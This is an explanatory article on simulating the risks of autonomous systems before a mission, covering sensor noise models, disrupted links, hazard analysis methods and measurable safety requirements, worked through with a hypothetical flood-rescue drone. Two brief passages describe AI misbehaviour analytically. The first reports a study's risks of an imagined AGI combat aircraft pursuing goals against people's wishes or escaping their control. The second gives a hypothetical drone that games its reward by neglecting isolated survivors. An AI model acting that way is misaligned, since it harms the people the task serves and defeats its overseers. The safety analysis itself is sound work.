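# Simulating the risks of autonomous systems before a mission: sensor noise, disrupted communication and the design of guardrails

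## What does it mean to simulate an autonomous system's risks before a mission?

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that can sense, decide and act for a time without a person directing each step. Examples can include drones, driverless vehicles, uncrewed ships, satellites and teams of AI agents that exist only as software. A mission is one bounded task for such a system in a specified place and under specified conditions. To simulate a mission's risks, engineers run the system's software in an artificial version of that place and deliberately make the conditions worse. They corrupt the sensor data, delay or cut messages, change the wind or traffic, and record when the system does something dangerous. They use the results to improve the design, usually by limiting what the system may do, and to help decide whether to send it at all.

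With older machines, a human operator handled much of this risk. For example, a pilot who distrusts an altimeter can look out of the window. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), when there is no operator, responsibility for safety shifts largely to the people who design, build and test the system.

### A drone over a flooded valley

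A hypothetical drone searches a flooded valley for stranded people. Its camera detects people and rooftops, and its rangefinder measures its height above the surface below by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. A radio link carries five messages a second between the drone and an operator on higher ground. The drone flies its search pattern on its own, but the operator must approve each descent.

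At five messages a second, the normal gap between messages is 0.2 seconds. If a ridge blocks the radio for three seconds, fifteen messages are lost, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 30 metres in that time.

The Department of Defense calls a system "human in the loop" when a person must approve or reject its proposed actions, "human on the loop" when a person watches and steps in only if something goes wrong, and "human out of the loop" when nobody oversees it. One system can pass through all three in a single mission. The drone has a human on the loop while it searches and a human in the loop when it needs approval to descend. Testers have to examine the switch between the two, including the case where the design relies on a person to intervene and nobody does.

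### The loop, and where bad information enters it

The drone's software repeats four steps many times a second. It senses by taking readings from the camera, the rangefinder and the other instruments. It estimates the drone's position, speed and surroundings by combining those readings in a program called the state estimator. It decides what to do next, and it acts by changing the speed of the motors. The action moves the drone, which changes the next readings. Military writers call a nearly identical cycle the OODA loop, for observe, orient, decide, act.

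In most real drones, a separate piece of software handles each step. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, describe a typical arrangement in which modules for perception, localisation and mapping, planning, control, and communication pass messages to one another. Several loops also run at once, with a slow one picking the next point on the route while a fast one keeps the aircraft level.

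A false sensor reading can make an autonomous system miss its target without detecting the error. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, write r for the state the system is supposed to reach, x for its true state and y for the estimate it derives from its sensors. The software has no access to x, so it can only compute an error e = r − y and act until e is zero. Suppose a drone's rangefinder reads two metres too high, so that y = x + 2. Then e is zero when x = r − 2. If the drone is told to hover at 10 metres, it hovers at 8 and logs its height as 10.

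Bad information can enter through the sensors or through the links, which are the paths that carry data and commands between sensors, software parts, vehicles and people. Sensor noise covers every difference between what a sensor reports and the truth, whether random scatter, constant offset, drift, delay or missing readings. The Department of Defense warns that an adversary or a fault can disrupt, deny or deceive a datalink. For the drone, disruption may mean that messages arrive late or with gaps, denial that they stop, and deception that it receives an approval the operator never sent. Even a genuine approval can do harm if it arrives two seconds late, because the scene has changed since the operator approved it. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) treat connectivity as an engineering discipline of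 its own, beside software and AI, reasoning that sensors, AI and operators are of little use together unless they can exchange information in time.

Errors from either place spread, because noise, delay or poor calibration in one step of the loop can cause larger problems in all the later ones. The Department of Defense lists, as one consequence of poor testing, a system that fails even though every component works. Testing each part with clean inputs will not reveal this kind of failure. Replaying recorded data, which Hobbs and colleagues say is common in traditional spacecraft testing, will not reveal it either, because the next reading is the same whatever the software decides. A useful simulation has to close the loop, so that a wrong decision leads to a new position, a new reading and perhaps a worse decision.

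### Hazard, failure, risk and the other terms

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. For example, it is a hazard if the drone descends on an outdated approval, and whether anyone is harmed depends on what is underneath. A failure is an event in which the system breaks a stated safety or mission requirement, so without a written requirement, no simulated flight can be counted as a failure. *Black box safety validation*, a Stanford AI Lab blog article on testing such systems from the outside, treats a complete and realistic set of requirements, down to common-sense driving rules, as a necessary part of safety.

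Risk combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. The simplest measure is the sum R = Σ pᵢcᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of loss i and cᵢ is its severity. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand units equals the certain loss of one. Many people would dispute this when the units are lives, so designers often set a separate limit on the worst outcomes.

A disturbance is anything the tester varies to challenge the system, such as noise, a lost message, a gust or another vehicle's movement. Fault injection means deliberately inserting a disturbance into a running system or simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals for testing with disturbances: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A single simulated crash meets the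 first goal but gives almost no information about the probability of failure.

The operational design domain is the written set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. For the drone, these might be daylight, wind below 12 metres a second and no radio gap longer than two seconds. If the drone fails within these limits, the design is at fault. Outside them, the question is whether the drone can detect that it has left its domain and do something safe.

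A guardrail is a design constraint that limits what the system may do or specifies what it must do when conditions worsen. Hobbs and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for software between the decision-making program and the vehicle that passes on safe commands and changes unsafe ones. They also distinguish hard constraints, which the system must never break, from soft ones, which it may break when it has no alternative.

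### Kinds of simulation

In an agent-based simulation, each vehicle, person or software agent follows its own rules, and the group's behaviour arises from their interactions. This method suits swarms, traffic and crowds.

Software-in-the-loop simulation runs the system's real software on an ordinary computer, with a simulated vehicle and simulated sensors in place of the physical ones. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in which language models fly drones. The simulated flights kept the same server, safety layer and instructions but replaced the aircraft with a simulated autopilot. Each model flew each mission five times, so any confidence interval for a pass rate is wide. At the 95 per cent level, five passes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48 per cent.

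Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects real flight computers or sensors to a simulated world, so the test includes real delays and electrical quirks. Engineers often run a processor-in-the-loop simulation first, in which only the computer is real.

Co-simulation connects two or more simulators, such as one for flight and one for radio, and has them exchange values at agreed times. Connecting them takes work because simulation platforms differ even in how they represent rotation.

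In human-in-the-loop simulation, a real person sits at the controls during a simulated mission. For the drone, this would show how long an operator takes to approve a descent and how often they approve one that should not happen.

No single kind of test is enough, because a test that covers many conditions has to simplify and an accurate test costs too much to repeat often. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to alternate between the two. They start with large batches of cheap, simplified runs, set aside the conditions where the system clearly copes or fails, and use the accurate tests on the rest. If an accurate test contradicts the simplified runs, the cause is usually a flaw in the simplified model, which testers fix before continuing.

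### The working cycle

The work proceeds in six steps, which the drone can illustrate with invented figures.

1. Name the hazard. Engineers have formal methods of hazard analysis for this; here the hazard is that the drone descends although the operator's approval no longer fits the scene below.
2. Make it measurable. This is what it means to operationalise a risk: to turn words into variables, a measure and a threshold. The engineers record the true distance between the drone and the nearest person, wire or water surface, and count any run in which it drops below 3 metres as a failure.
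3. Choose the disturbances. They decide to vary the rangefinder's offset between zero and two metres, the radio gaps between zero and five seconds, and the wind.
4. Run and search. The computer flies thousands of descents, and a search program steers later runs towards the conditions that came closest to failure.
5. Turn failures into constraints. If most failures occur when the approval is more than a second old, which is five messages, the engineers add a rule: when the approval is older than one second, stop descending and hover.
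6. Run again with the constraints in place. The new rule may prevent the collisions and bring a new problem, such as a drone that stops so often in patchy reception that it drains its battery and reaches nobody.

Hobbs and colleagues did this for a real small satellite. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, chose where the satellite should point its sensor. The hazard was the Sun entering the sensor's view, so the sensor's line of sight had to stay at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The mission also required the satellite to stay within 30 degrees of an assigned direction. Before flight, the team ran thousands of simulations with textbook physics, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with the satellite's control hardware. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. They also showed that the network issued commands too often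 for the satellite to settle between movements, so the team lowered the rate. In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor at the required angle from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, it could no longer meet both requirements, and it turned away from the assigned direction to keep the Sun out of the sensor's view.

Ten runs on the right computer revealed defects that thousands of simpler runs had missed. The case is weaker evidence about corrupted information, because the team had not yet injected sensor or actuator faults into its hardware tests.

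The cycle also needs a stopping rule. *AeroEval* (2026) is a system that checks drone missions written by AI. In its main reliability experiment, the program may revise a mission at most 15 times. If no version passes by then, the run ends and a person takes over.

### Why the work starts early

Testing traditionally comes near the end of a project. Moving it earlier is called a left shift, because timelines are drawn from left to right. The Department of Defense wants testers involved as soon as requirements are being written, when a vague requirement is still easy to rewrite. Later, it is nearly impossible to test. The department also says that safety is harder to achieve when teams fix dangers only after a flight reveals them, or add safety monitors to a finished design. Guardrails developed through simulation are most useful while the design can still change to accommodate them.

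Early simulation also offers a way to close what Hobbs and colleagues call the trust gap: nobody will fly a system that lacks testing, so it gets little testing. Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that many commercial drone developers rely heavily on real flights alone because they lack time, money or equipment.

Real flights cannot cover every combination of conditions an autonomous system might face. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates, each with many variables, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. For example, nine factors with ten settings each give a billion combinations, and one drone flying them back to back at 20 minutes each would need about 38,000 years. A thousand computers, each simulating a hundred times faster than real time, would finish in under five months. Three more factors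 would raise that to about 380 years, so even in simulation testers have to search for failures instead of trying every combination. Some autonomy software also runs properly only in real time, which removes much of simulation's advantage.

Another weakness of field trials is that testers usually cannot control or repeat the conditions, as *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineering centre (NREC), points out. If the drone's second software version flies better than its first, the cause may be the software or calmer wind. A simulator can give both versions the same gust at the same point in the flight. Live flights are still necessary, and the Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to them, because only measurements from the real valley can show whether the simulated one resembles it.

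## Which risks should be simulated, and how is a hazard made measurable?

No simulator can try every combination of conditions, so engineers have to choose which hazards to simulate, and they make most of that choice on paper. Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) observe in *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* that hazard analysis still rests mainly on human reasoning, past experience and simple tools such as checklists and spreadsheets. With more systematic methods, an analyst can look for commands that would be unsafe, remove parts of the system one at a time, or ask a fixed set of questions about every exchange between a person and a machine.

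### Looking for unsafe commands

Older methods of safety engineering examine how each component of a machine could fail. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) calls this impractical for complex systems, because some of their properties emerge only when components interact. Accidents can also happen when every component works, as when the search drone obeys a genuine approval that arrived too late. Leveson makes this point central to her method in the *STPA Handbook*.

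Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, usually fewer than a dozen.
2. Model the control structure. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up.
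3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would create a hazard in some circumstances.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to one command for the search drone, "stop and hover".

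| How the command is unsafe | What happens in the valley |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A person wades under the descending drone and it keeps coming down |
| Somebody gives it in the wrong situation | The drone hovers in the path of a rescue helicopter |
| It comes too early or too late | At 1 metre a second, a two-second delay costs 2 metres of height |
| It lasts too long or too short a time | The drone hovers until it lacks the battery charge to fly home |

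The fourth step matters most for simulation because it supplies the disturbances. Every controller, human or machine, acts on an internal picture of what it controls, which STPA calls the process model. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) stresses that this model reflects reality imperfectly and may be wrong. If the drone's video freezes for five seconds, the operator may still see clear water and approve a descent onto a swimmer. The decision was reasonable given what the operator saw, so the condition to simulate is frozen video, and the engineers can vary how long the freeze lasts.

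Analysts can do all this before anyone builds the system. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues set out to find the safety requirements for a hypothetical flight test before development began. In the test, a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another, while separate software prevented collisions and a safety pilot on board stood ready to take over.

### Coordination, and the Valkyrie drones

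Basic STPA gives little guidance on controllers that depend on one another's decisions. *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) adds four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements for analysts to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) notes that coordination involves more than communication. Two operators, for example, may hear each other perfectly while each assumes the other is watching the battery.

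The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment applied the extended method, STPA-Coordination, to Valkyrie, a system that lets a small team control several reconnaissance drones at once. It did so for a five-day operator course in early 2024. Stensrud, Berby and colleagues (2025) report in *Certifying Unmanned Systems* that the course consisted of about a day and a half of theory, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Each flight added a new training objective. The students began with one drone within sight and went on to missions out of sight, emergency procedures and flying in the dark. In the trial examination, a team had to watch a road and a crossing road while searching an area. One student, the mission operator, assigned the tasks and studied what the drones found, while the other, the vehicle operator, handled launches, landings and batteries. They swapped roles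 halfway through.

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, analysed two of these trial examinations, both held on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the other finished under low cloud with poor visibility. The researchers used voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Their control structure connected the instructor, the two operators, up to three drones and the onboard software, which includes a fallback module called HAL. They also mapped the work as a network whose links were information ("Drone 2 low battery"), commands ("Track vehicle") or coordination, for example during an emergency landing. They then checked the nine elements for unsafe control actions.

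Most of the problems found were in how people and machines worked together. Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or a suggestion, especially when they swapped roles, and this delayed tasks. When several drones were flying, spoken alerts such as "new detection" at times overwhelmed the operators, and they missed cues. The fallback procedures worked reliably when a link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the software would favour and whether a drone would continue its task. Testing the fallback software alone would not have revealed this confusion.

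The researchers therefore proposed an interface that shows each task's status and who has command authority, and a filter that ranks alerts by importance. They also wanted training scenarios with adversaries that move and react, and stronger fail-safe behaviour in HAL and in an emergency module named Captain Sully.

The study shows that these problems occur but not how often, since it gives no rate of missed alerts or misread orders. It concludes that the new constraints and training directly improved the operators' work, but it does not compare operators with and without them. A simulation could measure how often operators miss alerts as the number of alerts per minute rises.

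The method can also produce more material than a team can simulate. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach* (Pennington, 2024) applied it to an autonomous wingman for fighter pilots and identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Pennington and colleagues report that such a model takes 54 hours to build. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) derived 139 design constraints from a single coordination relationship in an autonomous space system.

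### Removing one link or node at a time

An analyst can start from what people and machines need to know instead of from commands. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes the three connected networks that Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) uses to represent a system. The task network contains goals and tasks, the social network shows who communicates with whom, and the information network contains what they know and pass on. In the "broken links" version, the analyst deletes one link, asks who now lacks what, writes down the possible consequences, then restores the link and moves to the next. The procedure might run as follows for the drone, with a rescue boat added to the scene.

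| Deleted link | Resulting risk | What a simulation could record |
|---|---|---|
| Drone to operator: camera image | The operator approves a descent from an old picture | Age of the image at approval |
| Drone to operator: battery level | The operator extends the search too long | Charge left on the way home |
| Operator to drone: approval | The drone hovers uselessly over stranded people | Time spent waiting |
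| Operator to drone: order to stop | The drone finishes a descent the operator tried to end | Closest distance to a person |
| Boat to operator: boat's position | The operator approves a descent into the boat's path | Closest distance to the boat |

The procedure examines the loss of each link thoroughly but is weak on simultaneous losses. A ridge that blocks the radio would break the first four links together, and someone who has examined them one at a time may never consider a drone that can neither report nor receive orders. Five links can break in 31 combinations and twenty in more than a million, so nobody will work through them all by hand. Deleting a link also oversimplifies most real disruption, in which messages arrive late, out of order or incomplete.

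The companion method starts from work domain analysis, which maps a system from its purposes and values, through its functions, down to its physical objects. In the "broken nodes" version, the analyst supposes that one item on the map fails, which may be a physical object such as a camera or a value. For example, the drone's designers may value both finding people quickly and not endangering them. If the second value fails, the drone flies low over a crowded roof because the pictures are better from there.

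Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, used both methods on an uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person. The aircraft was imaginary, since the purpose was to find risks before anyone built one. The risks fell into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, when the system does its job badly;
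- goal alignment, when it pursues goals at odds with what people want;
- super-intelligence, when it outstrips the people who are supposed to manage it;
- over-control, which, as the name suggests, means that one part of the system exercises too much control;
- enfeeblement, when people lose skills or abilities because they rely on the machine.

According to Salmon and colleagues, existing defence design processes can deal with most of the performance risks. Goal alignment and super-intelligence are new to conventional safety management, and for the risks beyond poor performance they call for controls on the developers, within the AI and in the wider organisation. In an earlier study, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), the same group used only broken nodes and had already judged performance to be the lesser concern. The most critical risks they found arose when the AI achieved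 its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or when people could no longer manage it. The method probably helped them identify such risks, because a map that includes values prompts the analyst to ask what happens when one fails. But no such aircraft existed to check the answers against, so the five categories record what informed people could foresee without measuring how probable it is.

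### Questioning every exchange between person and machine

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, begin with two OODA loops side by side, one for the person and one for the machine. The loops may run at very different speeds. They interact wherever an action in one feeds the "observe" stage of the other. The analyst draws the activity, marks these interactions, applies a general list of failure modes, adapts the relevant ones to the system, and traces each to its causes and effects.

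Part of the list concerns human intent, that is, whether the person uses the output as the designer meant or misuses, abuses or ignores it. The rest concerns the machine's behaviour.

- Accuracy: how probable is an acceptable response?
- Bias: do the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern?
- Variability: does the same input always bring the same response?
- Stability: how much does the output change when the input changes slightly?
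- Uncertainty: does the system take account of how reliable its inputs are, and report how confident it is?
- Robustness: does performance decline gracefully at the edge of the design domain and just beyond?

The worked example is an invented assistant for air traffic controllers, based on an incident in December 2023. An aircraft's crew had declared a fuel emergency, and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. In the example, a crew unexpectedly asks to land. The controller and the AI each work out where the aircraft could fit into the landing sequence, and the controller decides whether to accept the AI's recommendation. For this one exchange, the list yields three possible problems. The recommendation could keep changing, the controller could be unable to understand it, or understanding it could take too long.

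An incomprehensible recommendation wastes the time it was supposed to save. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, or may accept them without understanding them. The cause may be unfamiliar data at the edge of the system's domain, or an algorithm that reshuffles the whole sequence after a tiny change in its input. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the controller near the edge of the domain, designing for a wider domain than the system is expected to meet, training people to judge when to trust the system, and watching for unusual patterns of acceptance. They concede that the edge may be hard to detect.

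Some failures have a simple fix. Suppose the drone shows a green light when it rates a landing spot more than 50 per cent likely to be safe, and red otherwise. An estimate that wavers between 49 and 51 makes the light flicker. If the light turns green only above 55 and red only below 45, the same wavering no longer changes the light. Engineers call this hysteresis, and it can stop one failure from causing others.

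The example was worked through on paper, without controllers or software, so it cannot show that the method would have caught the real incident. Several of its questions suit simulation, though, because they are already close to measurements. For example, a tester can check stability by shifting the input slightly and recording how far the output moves.

### From a named risk to a number

To make a risk such as "the drone might get too close to someone" measurable, engineers must choose a variable, a measure and a threshold. The variable is a quantity that the simulator records at each moment, such as the distance to the nearest person. The measure reduces a whole flight to one number, in this case the smallest distance reached. The threshold separates acceptable flights from failures. The table lists all three for risks of the kinds found above, with invented thresholds.

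| Risk | Variable | Measure for one flight | Failure if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous closeness | Distance to nearest person, wire or water surface | Smallest value | below 3 m |
| Outdated approval | Age of approval during descent | Largest value | above 1 s |
| Unstable advice | Recommended landing spot | Changes per minute | above 2 |
| Alert overload | Alerts without a response in 10 s | Share of all alerts | above 5% |

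The first row uses the smallest distance because an average would hide a brief near-collision. A threshold needs a justification, such as the reach of the rotors plus the distance a gust can push the drone. The variable has to come from the simulated world rather than the drone's own log, because the log contains the sensor error the test is meant to expose.

A variable may also stay within its safe range when a failure is already unavoidable. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum safe distance from the lead aircraft but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The same can happen to the drone. At 4 metres above the water, descending at 2 metres a second, it is still a metre above its minimum height. If it can slow by at most 1 metre a second every second, it needs v²/2a = 2²/2 = 2 metres to stop, so it will descend to 2 metres. A better variable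 is the height left after the hardest possible braking, which is already below the minimum when the drone is at 4 metres.

### Computing by how much a requirement holds

Many requirements involve time as well as a limit, and signal temporal logic is a formal language for stating them. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as h ≥ 3 for a height h in metres. Putting G[0,6] before a statement means it must hold at every moment for the next 6 seconds, and F[0,2] means it must hold at some moment within the next 2 seconds.

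The language also defines a robustness value, ρ, which measures by how much a flight meets or breaks the requirement. (Larwood and colleagues' list uses "robustness" in a different sense.) For the requirement h ≥ 3, the value at each moment is h − 3. "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval, and "at some moment" takes the largest. For two requirements joined by "and", ρ is the smaller of their values; for "or", it is the larger. If ρ is positive, the flight met the requirement by that margin; if it is negative, the flight fell short by that amount. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues use the same sign convention for their safety constraints.

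Suppose the drone gets approval to descend from 10 metres to 5, and its rangefinder reads 2 metres too high. A gust pushes it slightly below its target. The simulator records these heights, in metres:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the drone's log | 10.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| True height | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
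| True height minus 3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The requirement G[0,6](h ≥ 3) means that the drone must stay at least 3 metres up throughout. The smallest number in the bottom row is −0.6, so ρ = −0.6 and the flight failed by 60 centimetres. The drone's log gives ρ = 4.4 − 3 = 1.4 for the same requirement, which is a comfortable pass.

The result depends on the wording of the requirement as well as the data. A more lenient version might let the drone drop below 3 metres as long as it is back at that height or above within 2 seconds, written G[0,4] F[0,2](h ≥ 3). For each second from 0 to 4, the computer takes the largest value in the bottom row over that second and the next two, which gives 5.0, 3.2, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The smallest is 0.1, which is positive, so the flight passes. Whether a 2-second dip is acceptable depends on what lies below the drone, which the formula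 does not include.

ρ is more useful to a search program than a plain pass or fail, because it shows how close each flight came to failing. A flight that passes by 0.1 metres is a better place to look for failures than one that passes by 5 metres. But because the score for an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment, a dip of 0.6 metres gets the same score whether it lasts one second or a minute. Requirements in different units are also hard to combine. If a flight has 0.5 metres and 0.4 seconds to spare, taking the smaller number compares a distance with a time. Engineers usually rescale such quantities first, and the scale they choose affects which failures the search targets.

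### What the analysts miss, and what simulation can add

The results of all these methods depend on who applies them and what those people think to ask. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin developed another extension of STPA, applied it to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and found causes of danger that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Johnson likewise found hazardous situations missing from an official analysis of uncrewed aircraft. Such results are usually used to argue for the newer method, but they also show that a competent analysis can be incomplete without anyone noticing, and this applies to the newer method too. The comparisons also come from a small group of connected researchers. Leveson supervised both theses, and Johnson later supervised Pennington's and Matarazzo's. Independent teams analysing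 the same system separately would provide better evidence of how much the results vary.

Huck and colleagues rely less on human imagination by having a computer do part of the search for hazards. Their method first uses a formal model of the system to generate the behaviours that lead to an unsafe state, then examines them in a detailed simulation. They demonstrated it on an industrial robot that works alongside people. The search is exhaustive only within the model, so it misses any behaviour that the model omits.

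The methods also give no probabilities, and a list of 290 scenarios mixes trivial risks with deadly ones. They are meant to identify risks, leaving the numbers to simulation, but simulation supplies only some of those numbers. Suppose the drone fails in 4 per cent of simulated descents with a radio gap longer than a second, and never otherwise. If such gaps occur in 5 per cent of real descents, the overall failure rate is 0.04 × 0.05, or 2 in 1,000. If they occur in 20 per cent, it is 8 in 1,000. The 4 per cent comes from the simulator, but the frequency of the gaps has to come from radio measurements in the valley.

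Even this division of labour does not work for some risks. In a goal-alignment failure, the system may be doing exactly what the measure rewards. If designers score the drone by the number of people it finds per battery charge, it may learn to circle the crowded school and ignore isolated farmhouses, and a simulator that uses the same score will rate the flight highly. Adding a measure for neglected farmhouses solves that case, but only after somebody has thought of it. Researchers can stage known conflicts of this kind for AI agents and score their behaviour, but these tests do not cover conflicts that nobody has imagined.

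Enfeeblement is hard to measure for a different reason. Operators lose skill over months of watching a machine do the work, so no variable in a single simulated mission lasting minutes or hours can capture the loss. Engineers could bring the same operators back to the simulator every few months, turn off the automation without warning, and time how long they take to regain control. That would measure one part of the loss, but it would require a long study with real people. The simulator would also have to feel real enough. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues warn that simulators often fail to reproduce the stress of live operations and that trainees may take them less seriously.

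## How is sensor noise simulated, and what does it do to the system?

In the descent worked through above, the rangefinder read exactly two metres too high at every moment. Real sensors err less neatly, and simulations usually imitate them by adding several errors to the true value:

z(t) = x(t) + b + d(t) + n(t)

Here z is the reading, x is the true value, b is a constant bias, d is a drift that changes slowly, and n is a random error that changes with every reading. *Stochastic High Fidelity Simulation and Scenarios* (Gallo, 2021) uses this kind of model for the accelerometers and gyroscopes of a small fixed-wing drone.

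The terms differ mainly in how often the program draws a random number for them. Gallo's simulation draws b once per flight, so the sensor is off by the same amount throughout. It draws n again for every reading, a hundred times a second. A single starting number, called a seed, determines all the random draws in a flight, so engineers can replay a failure exactly. Gallo runs each scenario 100 times by default, because the draws in a single flight may happen to be favorable.

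### The usual models

The table applies the common noise models to the search drone, with invented figures. The subscript k is the reading's number, and w is a small random step.

| Error | Usual model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | n drawn independently for each reading, usually from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution | Height readings scatter by 0.5 m |
| Constant bias | b drawn once per flight | The rangefinder reads 0.5 m high all day |
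| Random walk | dₖ₊₁ = dₖ + wₖ | Steps of 1 cm typically add up to 1 m after 10,000 readings |
| Gauss–Markov drift | dₖ₊₁ = φdₖ + wₖ, with φ just below 1 | With the same steps and φ = 0.999, the drift stays around 0.2 m |
| Saturation | Values beyond a limit become the limit | At 60 m, a rangefinder with a 40 m limit reports 40 m |
| Dropout | Each reading goes missing with probability p | The water scatters the laser pulse and no reflection returns |
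| Delay | z(t) = x(t − τ) plus the other errors | At 10 m/s, a position 0.2 s old is 2 m behind |

The error in a random walk has no limit, since its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps. In Gauss–Markov drift, the factor φ pulls the error slightly back towards zero at each step. The two look alike over a few seconds, but their results differ greatly over an hour, so engineers need recordings of the real sensor that last about as long as the mission. Gallo uses a random walk plus a constant offset for the slow error that the upper atmosphere causes in satellite positions.

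Small errors also grow when the software adds them up. A drone that loses its satellite signal can work out its position from its measured acceleration. An uncorrected accelerometer bias of a = 0.01 m/s² then produces a position error of ½at², or 18 metres after one minute. Gallo built the simulation to test navigation without a satellite signal. In one scenario, the aircraft loses the signal after 100 seconds and flies on for about an hour.

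Simulated dropout can easily be milder than real dropout. *Learning to Fly* (2026), a study of drones that steer by camera, removes the visual input with a probability of 0.2 at each time step. If the steps are independent, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so the test will contain few long gaps. A real camera pointed at the sun's reflection on water can lose every frame until the drone turns. Missing data also clusters within an image. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026) simulates this by covering parts of depth images with square patches. The smallest are one pixel wide and represent speckle, and the largest are 30 pixels wide and represent reflective or featureless surfaces.

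The error from a late reading depends on how the drone is moving. If its position data is 0.2 seconds old, a drone flying east at 10 metres a second is 2 metres further east than the data shows. The error reverses if the drone flies west and disappears if it hovers, so a hover test will not reveal it. An estimator can allow for a reading's age if the time stamp is right, but a wrong time stamp makes it match the reading to the wrong moment. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a simulation for a driverless racing car in which testers can inject delays, constant offsets, Gaussian noise and values stuck at zero. Gallo's simulation is detailed, but it assumes that all sensors report instantly and share one clock.

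### Missed and invented objects

Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with many laser beams, need different noise models because they output images or point clouds. The dangerous errors are objects that the software misses or falsely detects. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) simulates fog, rain and snow by deleting lidar points at random. A point at distance d remains with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. With α = 0.02 per metre, 82 per cent of the points remain at 10 metres and 37 per cent at 50 metres. The paper also adds false points near the sensor, like those caused by droplets or snowflakes reflecting the beam. The perception software may then miss a distant car or report a nearby obstacle that does not exist.

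*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate indoors, simulates different faults for cameras and depth sensors. To imitate dim light, it darkens the camera image unevenly and adds the noise caused by the random arrival of light and by the sensor's electronics. For depth sensors, it deletes readings where glass would keep the signal from returning, and distorts distances near corners, where light bounces more than once before it returns.

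### What averaging removes

State estimators combine many readings, so the effect of sensor error depends on how much of it remains in the combined estimate. Suppose the drone hovers and averages 25 height readings, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.5/√25 = 0.1 metres. But if every reading is 0.5 metres too high, the average is too, and taking more readings does not reduce the error.

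Many real errors lie between independent and constant. If the errors of any two readings have a correlation of ρ, the scatter of an average of n readings is σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). With σ = 0.5 metres, ρ = 0.5 and 25 readings, this gives 0.36 metres. Taking more readings would barely help, because the scatter cannot fall below σ√ρ, or 0.35 metres.

An estimator that assumes independent errors will report an uncertainty of 0.1 metres in all these cases, because it does not account for bias. If a rule lets the drone descend only when the reported uncertainty is at most 0.3 metres, the drone will be allowed to descend even when bias has made its height estimate wrong by 0.5 metres.

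### From a wrong reading to a wrong decision

A common estimator, the Kalman filter, predicts the next value from the last estimate and the drone's motion, then corrects the prediction with the new reading:

estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

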